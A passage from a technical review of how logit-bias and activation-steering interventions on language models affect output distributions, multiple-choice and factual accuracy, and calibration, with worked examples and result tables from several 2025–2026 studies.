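Steering generally can't do this. Entesari and colleagues note that adding vectors just before the unembedding matrix produces only a limited set of distributions, which need not include P*. A fixed table of token biases has the same problem. Only output-layer methods that can calculate a new bias for every prefix have the theoretical advantage.

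### What a fixed bias leaves out

The ideal bias depends on what a token leads to. Suppose a model answers a sum with an opening word and then a number. It opens with "First" or "Obviously", each with probability 0.5. After "First" it gives the right number 90% of the time, and after "Obviously" only 10%. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and λ is 0.72, so exp(1/λ) is about 4. The averages for the two opening words are

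"First": 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7

"Obviously": 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3

The ideal intervention therefore raises the probability of "First" from 0.5 to 3.7/5.0, or 0.74. It also favours the right number at the next step, and overall accuracy rises from 50% to 80%.

An intervention that scores each token in isolation gives neither opening word a reward, so it leaves their probabilities at 0.5 each and applies the same bias as before to the right number. Accuracy rises to only 64%, with a divergence of 0.10 over the whole answer. A weaker version of the ideal intervention would reach the same accuracy with a divergence of 0.04. A fixed bias could not do even as well as the token-by-token intervention, because the right number changes from one sum to the next.

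*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) calls the missing part the future correction and proves that leaving it out gives the exact result only at the last token. This holds even if the reward is a sum of scores for individual words, as a reward for simple language might be, because a simple word can begin a phrase that needs difficult words to finish it.

Ignoring later tokens also changes the relative probabilities of equally likely answers. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three random binary digits, under the rule that exactly one must be a 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely under the original model, so each should have probability 1/3. An intervention that only bans impossible digits at each step leaves the first digit equally likely to be 0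 or 1. If it is a 1, the rest must be zeros, so 100 gets probability 1/2 and the other two strings get 1/4 each.

Calculating the exact bias would require averaging over every possible continuation, which is impossible for ordinary text, so practical methods estimate it. FUDGE does this with a classifier that predicts an attribute of the finished text. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a predictor of how much text will follow each candidate token, and uses it to favour tokens that lead to shorter answers. How close such a method comes to P* depends on its predictor.

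The difference between two models' logits can also serve as an estimate of the ideal bias. If one model is the original and the other has been trained until it reaches P*, the difference in their log-probabilities equals the ideal bias, up to a constant that has no effect. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) warns that this may not hold for an arbitrary scoring model. For instance, the difference between DExperts' expert and anti-expert is not guaranteed to be close to the ideal bias.

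Looking only one token ahead may sometimes make little difference. *PoEM* (2026) combines the predictions of several existing models one token at a time to predict the result of training a model by reinforcement learning. Correcting for the difference between this and the exact combination of whole answers barely changed the reward. In all six settings, the token-by-token version was closer to the trained model than the exact combination was. The existing models had probably already learned which tokens lead to good answers, so these results may not apply to a fixed table of word scores.

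### A logit change that ruins the answers

P* is the closest distribution to the original for a given reward, but an output-layer intervention can also move very far from the original and get little in return, as Hu, Huang and colleagues found in *CARE* (2025). Their pilot study tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts a second model's logits from those of the main model:

z' = z − α z(second model)

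The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second was a version of it without safety training, prompted to ignore moral and legal limits. Subtracting the second model's outputs should make harmful continuations less likely because that model favours them.

As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. Hu and colleagues also measured answer quality on the questions the model had answered safely without intervention. GPT-4o compared each of the model's answers with one GPT-4o had written, and the model's win rate fell from 64.5% to almost zero. An output-layer intervention can therefore destroy useful behaviour even though it preserves the model's internal computation on a fixed prefix.

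The formula explains much of the damage because, at α = 1, it cancels everything the two models agree on. If both give "Paris" a logit of 10 and "banana" a logit of 0 after "The capital of France is", the subtraction leaves both words at 0, so the model is equally likely to write either. DExperts avoids this because it subtracts the logits of one extra model from those of another and keeps the main model's logits. The collapse in CARE therefore does not show that every output-layer method fails at high strength. The collapse may also account for part of the apparent gain in safety, since a classifier is unlikely to find usable harmful instructions in nonsense.

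When Hu and colleagues applied the same subtraction only after a safety classifier had flagged the text, and regenerated the flagged part, the win rate stayed at 49.63% and the share of harmful answers fell to 4.57%. They did not test activation steering, so their results don't show which family of interventions does less damage.

A second output-layer method, ARGS, adds a classifier's safety score to the logits of the ten most likely tokens and discards the other tokens. At its highest strength and without gating, ARGS kept a win rate of 53.12%, far higher than contrastive decoding's, but it hardly reduced harmful answers, which still made up 11.59% of the total.

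## Knowledge and multiple-choice accuracy

Researchers usually use MMLU to check whether an intervention has damaged a model's knowledge. It has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law and medicine to abstract algebra. If accuracy hardly changes, they tend to conclude that the model's knowledge is intact. Stable accuracy is reasonable evidence of this for activation steering, but it may be no evidence for a logit bias because of how software often scores the test.

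### How software scores a letter

Each prompt contains a question and four options labelled A to D, and ends where the answer letter belongs. The software runs the model once, compares the log-probabilities of the four letters at that position, and takes the most probable letter as the answer, even if some other token is more probable. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), which used activation steering to improve answers about different cultures, describes this kind of scoring.

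A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token, so the software is in effect comparing logits. With an output-layer bias b, the gap between two letters becomes

z'(A) − z'(B) = z(A) − z(B) + b(A) − b(B)

If all four letters receive the same bias, or none receives any, the b terms cancel for every pair. The ranking of the letters then stays the same on every question, so the score doesn't change.

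Letter-scored MMLU compares only the logits of the answer letters, so biases on other tokens don't affect accuracy. If a developer adds 100 to the logit of "the", the model can write nothing but "the", yet its MMLU accuracy doesn't change. A style bias that leaves the letters alone also can't change the score, however strong it is, so the unchanged score isn't evidence that the model has kept its knowledge.

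The blind spot disappears if the model has to write its answer, because a favoured token can then displace the letter or change the reasoning before it. Even without written answers, the test can detect damage from most activation steering, because a vector added at a middle layer changes the four logits by amounts that depend on the question. The exception is a vector added between the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which acts as a fixed bias on the letters.

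### Losing accuracy without losing knowledge

A bias that treats the letters unequally causes the opposite problem. Suppose the logits for a question are 2.0 for A, 3.0 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D, and B is correct. A bias of 1.5 on A raises its logit to 3.5, and the model gets the question wrong. The same happens on any question where A's logit is less than 1.5 below the correct letter's.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, 20 for each letter, and the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. If A trails by less than 1.5 in 15 of the 60 correct answers that aren't A, the bias changes those 15 to A and makes them wrong. It may also correct, say, three of the five questions where the answer was A but the model chose another letter. Accuracy then falls from 80% to 68%. A large enough bias would lower it to 25%, because the model would always answer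 A. Subtracting the bias recovers all 80 correct answers.

This could happen by accident. "A" is also an English word, so a table of word scores like SWAI's may well give it a different score from "B", "C" and "D", which are rare in news articles. It is unknown whether SWAI has this effect.

To check whether a fixed preference for certain letters caused the accuracy loss, an evaluator can ask each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter, and add up the logits for each option. Every option then receives the same total bias, b(A) + b(B) + b(C) + b(D), which cancels in the comparison. If the loss disappears under rotation, the letter preference caused it. The same check would show how much of a loss under steering has this cause.

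### Small changes under activation steering

Reported changes in MMLU accuracy under steering range from almost nothing to losses of more than 15 points. *TopoSteer* (2026) found small changes when it steered five Llama and Qwen models towards conscientiousness with a coefficient of 1.0. The largest was a loss of 1.66 points in an 8B Llama model, and accuracy in the 32B Qwen model changed by at most 0.26 points.

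Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA vectors for three behaviours in six models, at strengths of 1.5 and −1.5. They describe the changes in accuracy as typically below 5%, and 29 of their 36 MMLU results changed by five points or less. But Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 59.6% to as low as 51.1%, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 46.1% to as high as 58.4%.

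The rise in accuracy is unlikely to come from new knowledge. A 7B Qwen model scored 74% without steering in *TopoSteer*, so something in this set-up, such as the answer format or a preference for certain answer letters, probably lowered the unsteered model's score. Steering may have partly removed this effect.

Llama's accuracy fell with all three vectors in both steering directions. This differs from SteerScope, where the effect on MMLU depended on the vector's sign. A loss in both directions looks more like a general disturbance, although a shift in which answer letters the model prefers could also produce it.

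Some of the unchanged scores are even harder to interpret. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% in every setting, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always gave the same letter could produce a constant score like this, and the test would then not detect any damage to its knowledge. On TriviaQA, an open-ended trivia test, each of the four Qwen models scored the same in every setting to one decimal place, although the same vectors changed one of these models' MMLU accuracy by up to 12.3 points. Answers actually written under steering seem unlikely to produce such constant scores, so these figures are weak evidence that knowledge survived.

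### A 16-point loss from a misplaced gate

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports a much larger loss of accuracy. In the main experiments, the researchers used a system prompt to make Llama 3.3 70B dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. They also measured MMLU accuracy with the same steering settings.

They compared a constant vector with two methods that use the paper's classifier as a gate, StTP and StMP. Both change a token only if its position ρ along the steering direction v, here a vector of length 1, is below the classifier's boundary m. StTP moves every such token to the same target position s:

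h' = h + (s − ρ)v

StMP moves it in proportion to its distance from the boundary:

h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 10, and α is 4. For a token just below the boundary, at −0.1, StTP moves the hidden state by 10.1 and StMP moves it by only 0.8. For honesty, the researchers set StTP's target 36 standard deviations above the mean position of honest answers. They calculated that standard deviation from whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens do, but the push is still very strong.

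The table shows how far each method restored the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100, and what happened to MMLU accuracy.

| Method on Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Constant vector | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

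StTP lowered Llama's accuracy by 16 points when steering towards honesty, but by only 4 when steering towards compassion. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary exam questions are neither honest nor dishonest, but many of their tokens fell below Llama's honesty boundary, so StTP pushed them all the way to the target although nothing needed correcting. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy with StTP stayed within about 0.6 points of the baseline for honesty and 2.5 for compassion. This fits the explanation, but moving the boundary on Llama and measuring accuracy again would test it more directly.

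At nearly the same honesty score, the constant vector lost less accuracy than StTP, so a gate that opens on unrelated text can reduce accuracy more than having no gate. StMP lost less accuracy partly because it steers tokens near the boundary more gently, but it also restored less honesty, so the methods aren't being compared at equal honesty.

At higher strengths, the constant vector for compassion lowered MMLU accuracy below 25%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so some responses probably contained no usable answer letter.

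### Auto Steer and the cost of writing an answer

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of similar size with Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire. A user describes the desired behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it. The tool then uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into interpretable features, to find the features that distinguish the two sets of examples. It changes the values of the distinguishing features while the model runs.

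Sprejer and colleagues chose three questions at random from each MMLU subject, 171 in total, and asked each question under 14 steering requests, such as "be funny" or "be concise". The models had to reason in writing before they answered. GPT-4o-mini rated each response on five-point scales for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
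|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, request in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on the smaller model and 12.1 on the larger one. The loss depended heavily on the behaviour. The smaller model's accuracy was 60.8% when steered towards concise answers, 32.2% towards humour and 24.7% towards an educational style. With 171 questions per behaviour, each of these figures has a standard error of three to four points, so chance can't explain such large differences. Also requesting the behaviour in the prompt raised the smaller model's overall accuracy to 52.9%, still far below its accuracy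 with the prompt alone.

Coherent responses were more often correct, with a correlation of about 0.3 in both models. This doesn't establish Sprejer and colleagues' interpretation that steering disrupts the computation behind accurate reasoning as well as the surface of the text. They counted any response without a valid answer tag as wrong, and incoherent text usually lacked one. A model could therefore have computed the right answer but been marked wrong because its text became incoherent before the tag. They also tested only the tool's default strength, so a weaker setting might have reduced accuracy much less.

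### Why the results differ

The studies used intervention strengths that can't be compared directly, and they required different kinds of answer. In letter scoring, the model has to rank four tokens correctly at a single position. In Sprejer and colleagues' test, it had to write a coherent argument and finish in the right format, so it could lose a point for repetition or rambling even if the relevant fact was still available inside the model. Part of the 17.8-point drop they measured may therefore come from a loss of writing ability.

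The effect on accuracy also depends on which behaviour is steered. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models towards judging arguments by their logical form, regardless of whether the content was believable. Accuracy fell sharply on factual questions as the steering suppressed meaning, but often held up better on formal logic tasks. This loss is close to what the intervention was meant to do, since a model that ignores content will do badly on questions about content.

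A good MMLU score doesn't guarantee that other abilities are intact either, because some interventions preserve MMLU accuracy and still lower accuracy in arithmetic.

### Proxy-tuning on knowledge tests

None of these MMLU studies tested an output-layer method. The clearest results for that family come from proxy-tuning, a way of giving a large model the benefits of fine-tuning without retraining it. The method runs a small model in two versions, before and after fine-tuning, and adds the difference between their logits to those of the large model:

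z' = z(large) + z(small, tuned) − z(small, untuned)

This is the DExperts formula with α = 1. The bias changes with the question and can favour one letter over another, so even a letter-scored test can detect damage. Suppose the large model gives the correct letter A a logit of 5.0 and B a logit of 4.0. If fine-tuning lowered the small model's logit for A by 0.5 and raised its logit for B by 1.0, the sums are 4.5 for A and 5.0 for B. The large model now answers B because of the small model's error, although its own hidden states are unchanged.

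Adding the models' token predictions together works only if the models share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's token predictions into predictions of the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. The method calculates a byte's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that fit the text so far and continue with that byte. The conversion preserves a model's distribution over text almost exactly, so any loss of knowledge would come from adding the models' predictions together.

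*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025) used proxy-tuning as a baseline on several knowledge tests. The table compares proxy-tuning with the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of the model. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and PopQA asks short-answer questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

| Test | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Proxy-tuning |
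|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 5.1 | 13.1 | 1.4 |
| Science questions | 29.8 | 56.3 | 11.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 10.4 | 30.6 | 2.8 |
| PopQA | 15.3 | 26.1 | 22.5 |

Proxy-tuning scored lower than both versions on three of the tests but higher than the pretrained model on PopQA. Merging the models' logits, another baseline, gave similar results, with 1.5 on MMLU-Pro, 10.5 on the science questions and 21.6 on PopQA.

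Much of the loss may come from answer format. Guessing among ten options would score about 10% on MMLU-Pro, so with a score of 1.4%, most answers were probably not in a form the scoring accepted. The gain on PopQA also makes a general loss of knowledge unlikely. Even so, an output-layer intervention can make a model much worse at answering factual questions correctly.

### MAPLE: both families on the same facts

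*MAPLE* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare both kinds of method directly, on the same questions. It used 1,303 facts from a March 2022 copy of Wikipedia, each with a single correct answer and a supporting sentence that appeared word for word in the public training data of OLMo2, an open model. OLMo2 therefore had a chance to learn every fact. The other models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had probably seen the same Wikipedia pages.

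The models had to write a short answer, such as the name of the religious order an abbey belonged to, so this test doesn't have the blind spot of letter scoring. They picked the most likely token at each step. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name or a known alias.

Joo and colleagues call the two output-layer methods decoding methods:

- DeCoRe also runs the model with ten of its retrieval heads switched off. These are attention heads that fetch information from earlier in the text. The method adjusts the token probabilities by contrasting the normal predictions with the impaired ones.
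- Activation Decoding adjusts the probabilities using the entropy, or spread, of activations at a layer about four fifths of the way through the network.

The two steering methods were ITI and CAA. Joo and colleagues trained ITI on TruthfulQA and applied it to 48 attention heads at a strength of 15. They built the CAA vectors from other facts in their collection and added them at a strength of 1.0.

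Overall accuracy can hide a lot of change. With DeCoRe, OLMo2 7B scored 46.89%, exactly as it did without any intervention, but it had got 23 new questions right and 23 others wrong. Joo and colleagues therefore report two measures:

Gain = newly correct answers / answers that were wrong before

Loss = newly wrong answers / answers that were correct before

If A is the original accuracy, the new accuracy is A(1 − Loss) + (1 − A) Gain. Loss is the more relevant measure here because it is the share of originally correct answers that an intervention made wrong. The table shows Loss in percent.

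| Model | DeCoRe | Activation Decoding | ITI | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 3.76 | 3.76 | 3.44 | 5.07 |
| OLMo2 32B | 2.31 | 3.28 | 1.46 | 4.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.96 | 11.21 | 4.09 | 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.78 | 0.55 | 2.19 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.46 | 6.83 | 3.79 | 8.95 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.58 | 3.17 | 1.24 | 4.19 |
| Unweighted mean | 4.1 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

The last row is a simple average over the six models, which the paper does not report. It doesn't support the idea that output-layer methods damage knowledge less. ITI turned the fewest correct answers into wrong ones, and the other three methods had similar results to each other.

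The ranking varies widely between models. On Qwen2.5 7B, the decoding methods broke 56 and 63 of the 562 correct answers, while ITI broke 23 and CAA 17. On Llama 3 8B, CAA broke 59 of 659, more than either decoding method. Without Qwen2.5 7B, the averages would be 3.0 for DeCoRe, 3.5 for Activation Decoding, 2.4 for ITI and 4.7 for CAA, making CAA the most damaging of the four.

Gains mostly made up for these losses. Across all six models, ITI corrected 108 wrong answers and broke 108 correct ones. DeCoRe corrected 181 and broke 161, Activation Decoding corrected 161 and broke 190, and CAA corrected 179 and broke 187. Joo and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question from the unaltered models at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, and took the most common answer. This produced an average Loss of 4.4%, so the damage from either family is about as large as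 the effect of some extra randomness.

### How strongly each method acted

ITI may have broken so few answers because it had little effect on the models. Joo and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong both with and without an intervention, and compared how highly the model ranked the first token of the correct answer in each case. ITI left this rank unchanged in 62.5% of cases on average, compared with 29.7% for DeCoRe, 34.7% for Activation Decoding and 33.3% for CAA. When the other three methods changed the rank, they lowered it more often than they raised it.

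This also helps explain why the ranking of the methods changes between models. On Qwen2.5 7B, the two decoding methods changed the token's rank more often than CAA did (83% to 84% of cases, against 69%) and broke more answers. On Llama 3 8B, CAA changed it more often (77%, against 74% for the decoding methods) and broke more. ITI doesn't fit this pattern on Qwen2.5 7B, where it changed fewer ranks than CAA but broke slightly more answers. Still, how much a method changed the predictions seems to matter at least as much as where it intervened.

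The rank changes measure strength only roughly, because they come from questions the models got wrong, while Loss comes from questions they got right. Joo and colleagues mostly used the settings recommended in the original papers and did not match the methods for strength. Different settings could change the order of the methods. In a separate check with random sampling, switching off 50 retrieval heads instead of 10 lowered DeCoRe's accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B from 40.2% to 37.5%.

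All four methods were also used to improve factual recall, whereas the usual argument for output-layer methods is that they can change something else, such as style, without harming knowledge. CAA had an extra advantage that it would not have if used to steer for politeness, because Joo and colleagues built its vectors from the same kind of facts and chose the layer that most changed the probability of the correct answer.

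DeCoRe and Activation Decoding are unusual among output-layer methods because they take their signal from the model's internal activity, so they need access to the network. They also compute a new adjustment at every step. A fixed style bias towards simple words, like SWAI's, could do less damage to factual answers, since it may rarely change an answer such as the name of an abbey's religious order. It could do more damage if the correct name is an unusual word and a wrong one is common.

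## Calibration of answer probabilities

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a model is in its answers. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of the correct letter from 0.9 to 0.6 on every question the model gets right. The model's accuracy stays the same, but a program that sends every answer below 0.8 to a human would now send all of these correct answers. Raj scores MMLU and ARC-Challenge under CAA by the share of questions answered correctly, which would not reveal such a change.

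A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For instance, 80% of the answers it gives with probability 0.8 should be correct.

### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A single answer is either right or wrong, so researchers sort answers with similar confidence into bins, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes, and compare averages:

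ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets four of them right, and gives the other five with a confidence of 0.6 and gets three right. Then

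ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05

Brier = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.205

If the model instead gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.7, its ECE would be zero, because it got seven right. But its confidence would no longer distinguish answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, and the Brier score would rise slightly, to 0.21.

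A model can also be well calibrated after losing ability. A model that guesses among four options and gives each a probability of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a calibration method called Iterate reduced a Mistral model's error on a version of ECE to about 0.05, but accuracy fell from 59.8% to 25.8%.

### Token probability and stated confidence

A model's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to the answer token or the number it writes when asked how sure it is. Many steering studies measure only the written number.

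Token probabilities and stated confidence can differ widely in calibration, and neither is always better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.684 for token probabilities and 0.149 for stated confidence, using Llama 3.1 8B on competition maths problems. One likely reason is that a model that has already written out a wrong solution assigns a very high probability to the number that follows from it. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) found that token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, where the model answers immediately.

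The two kinds of confidence also seem to be partly separate inside the model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) therefore builds a steering vector for each and splits the two vectors into a shared part and a part specific to each. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) builds vectors only for stated confidence, using the 25 answers a model gave the highest confidence ratings and the 25 it gave the lowest.

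Talking about uncertainty is different from either kind of calibration. Ong and colleagues found that steering towards thoroughness made a model disclose more uncertainty, but they scored whether its answers mentioned doubts, not whether the doubtful answers were more often wrong.

### What a logit bias does to a calibrated model

Let p be the probability of one answer. As before, adding δ to its logit multiplies its odds, p / (1 − p), by e^δ. Turning the new odds back into a probability gives

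p' = p e^δ / (1 − p + p e^δ)

With SWAI's bias of 1.5, a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.33, 0.5 becomes 0.82 and 0.9 becomes 0.98. If the model was calibrated before, the answers now assigned 0.82 are still right only half the time, so the bias has made the model miscalibrated without changing any hidden state. The gap between probability and accuracy is largest for answers that started at 0.32, which rise to 0.68.

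A bias towards one answer also makes the model underconfident when it gives a different answer. Suppose a calibrated model faces two kinds of question, each with options A and B, and gives A a probability of 0.32 on the first kind and 0.10 on the second. After a bias of 1.5 on A, it answers A to the first kind with confidence 0.68 but is right 32% of the time. It still answers B to the second kind and is right 90% of the time, but its confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.67.

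ECE largely misses this. If both kinds of answer fall into the same bin, the average confidence is 0.67 and the accuracy 61%, so ECE is only 0.06. A variant called class-wise ECE bins the probabilities of each option separately and compares them with how often that option is correct. Class-wise ECE is about 0.30 in this example, so a study of logit biases should report it too.

As with accuracy, a bias that treats all the answer letters alike has no effect on calibration if the software rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. SWAI's effect on calibration is unknown. An and colleagues discuss confidence scores, but these measure the GPT-4o judge's confidence in its assessment of a text's style.

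Activation steering can act much like a bias on an answer letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built CAA vectors from questions about social norms with answers labelled A, B and C, then changed which letter stood for which judgment. The vectors raised the score of the option in the original position in the labelling more than the score of the option with the original judgment. The effect persisted when the labels were X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, and came mainly from vectors at later layers. To the extent that a vector does this, it should distort calibration as the formula describes.

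### When changing the logits improves calibration

A constant bias improves calibration if it cancels a skew that the model already has. Suppose a model favours the letter A, so that A is correct only half the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.73. The model's odds for A are then too high by a factor of about e (2.7). If the same factor applies to every question, adding −1 to A's logit corrects the odds on all of them. Choosing the size of the bias requires questions with known answers, and the skew may differ on another test.

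Changing the temperature can also improve calibration. This divides every logit by a number T, which raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/T. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. That is an improvement if the model was right only 75% of the time. The order of the answers doesn't change, so a model that always picks the most likely letter keeps the same accuracy.

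A value of T chosen on one set of questions may not work well on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, a temperature carried over to a different domain raised a Llama model's ECE from 0.178 to 0.251. When a model samples a long answer, the temperature also changes which words it writes, so accuracy can change.

Steering just before the final normalisation layer can act like a rise in temperature, and so could also make an overconfident model better calibrated.

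Subtracting a known bias from the favoured logit restores the original probability. If the bias is 1.5, this turns 0.82 back into 0.5. Software that stores the original logits can skip this step. A program could select tokens using the biased probabilities and report confidence from the original ones, although the original probabilities still depend on any earlier tokens that the bias changed.

### Guided and contrastive decoding

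Output-layer methods that compute a new bias at every step can also greatly change a model's confidence. Classifier-free guidance compares a model's logits with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023), the method reduced the average entropy of Falcon 7B's predictions from 5.4 to 4.7. It also reordered some of the top tokens, which a change of temperature can't do.

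Lower entropy means the model is more confident, but not necessarily that it is right more often. It would improve calibration if the model were underconfident and worsen it if the model were overconfident.

Contrastive decoding can cancel out what two models agree on, as it did in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. When the second model is a weaker one, a correct answer can rank below a wrong one because both models give the correct answer a high probability. Suppose both models give "Paris" a probability of 0.8, while "Lyon" gets 0.10 from the strong model and 0.05 from the weak one. The simplest version of the method subtracts the weak model's log-probability from the strong model's, so it ranks "Lyon", with a score of 0.69, above "Paris", with a score of 0. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) identify this weakness in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*. Their alternative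 uses the trend across model sizes to estimate what an infinitely large model would predict, and it often did significantly better on five sets of commonsense questions.

### CORAL

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) describes a method that improves both accuracy and calibration. The paper calls the method steering, but it reads hidden states without changing them. It changes the probabilities of the answer options instead, so it is an output-layer intervention.

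CORAL runs the model once for each option, with the option written after the question, and averages the hidden states over the option's tokens at one layer. A small neural network, the probe, then predicts the correction that would bring the option's probability to 1 if the option is correct and to 0 if it is not. CORAL shifts these corrections so that they add up to zero, adds them to the original probabilities, sets any negative results to zero and rescales. If the original probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and the shifted corrections are −0.20, +0.30, −0.05 and −0.05, the new probabilities are 0.30, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05, so the model's answer changes from the first option to the second.

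The table shows results on ARC-Challenge. The probe had learned from two other sets of questions, on common sense and reading comprehension.

| Model | Accuracy without CORAL | Accuracy with CORAL | ECE without CORAL | ECE with CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.9% | 73.5% | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.3% | 74.4% | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.2% | 63.8% | 0.062 | 0.055 |

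Calibration sometimes improved more than accuracy. On MMLU, with a probe trained on other MMLU questions, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.033, but its accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 64.2%. Across the tests on new benchmarks, Miao and colleagues report average improvements of 14% in accuracy and 49% in ECE.

The gains show that the hidden states contain information about the right answer that the model's probabilities don't fully reflect. A fixed bias could not supply this information, because the information has to differ from question to question. CORAL was also trained on up to 10,000 questions with known answers, with the Brier score as its training target. It works only on multiple-choice questions. It also needs access to the hidden states, so it lacks one of the usual practical advantages of output-layer methods.

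### ITI's figures in the CORAL paper

Miao and colleagues also tested ITI, which edits hidden states. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, ITI left Mistral's accuracy at about 61.4% but raised its ECE from 0.032 to 0.120. DeepSeek's accuracy stayed at about 55.6% while its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.166. At face value, these results show that activation steering damaged both models' calibration without changing their accuracy.

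However, the ITI figures follow a pattern that separate measurements would be unlikely to produce. In all three models, ITI multiplies the ECE by 3.03 on ARC-Challenge, by 3.77 on a set of maths questions and by 0.37 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text. On OpenBookQA, a science test, ITI leaves every model's ECE unchanged to two decimal places of a percentage point. Accuracy follows the same pattern, with a ratio of 0.614 in every model on the maths questions. CORAL's results vary between models, as expected. Unless the constant ratios can be explained, the ITI figures are poor evidence of how steering affects calibration.

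### Steering stated confidence

Two studies from spring 2026 steer a model's stated confidence, and both find large improvements. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For questions where a model was confidently wrong, they replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one, which sharply lowered its confidence. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations with the wrong answer and with the correct one, recorded at ten attention heads and MLP blocks. They subtracted α times this vector while the model was rating its confidence. The answer was already in the prompt, so steering could not change it.

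The table shows the ECE of stated confidence at several strengths. NQOpen, like PopQA, asks for short factual answers.

| Model and test | No steering | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.245 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.295 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.201 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.188 | 0.217 |
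| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.338 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.318 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.074 |

As the strength increased, the error in Qwen fell and then rose. In Llama, it levelled off on the two factual tests but was still falling on MMLU.

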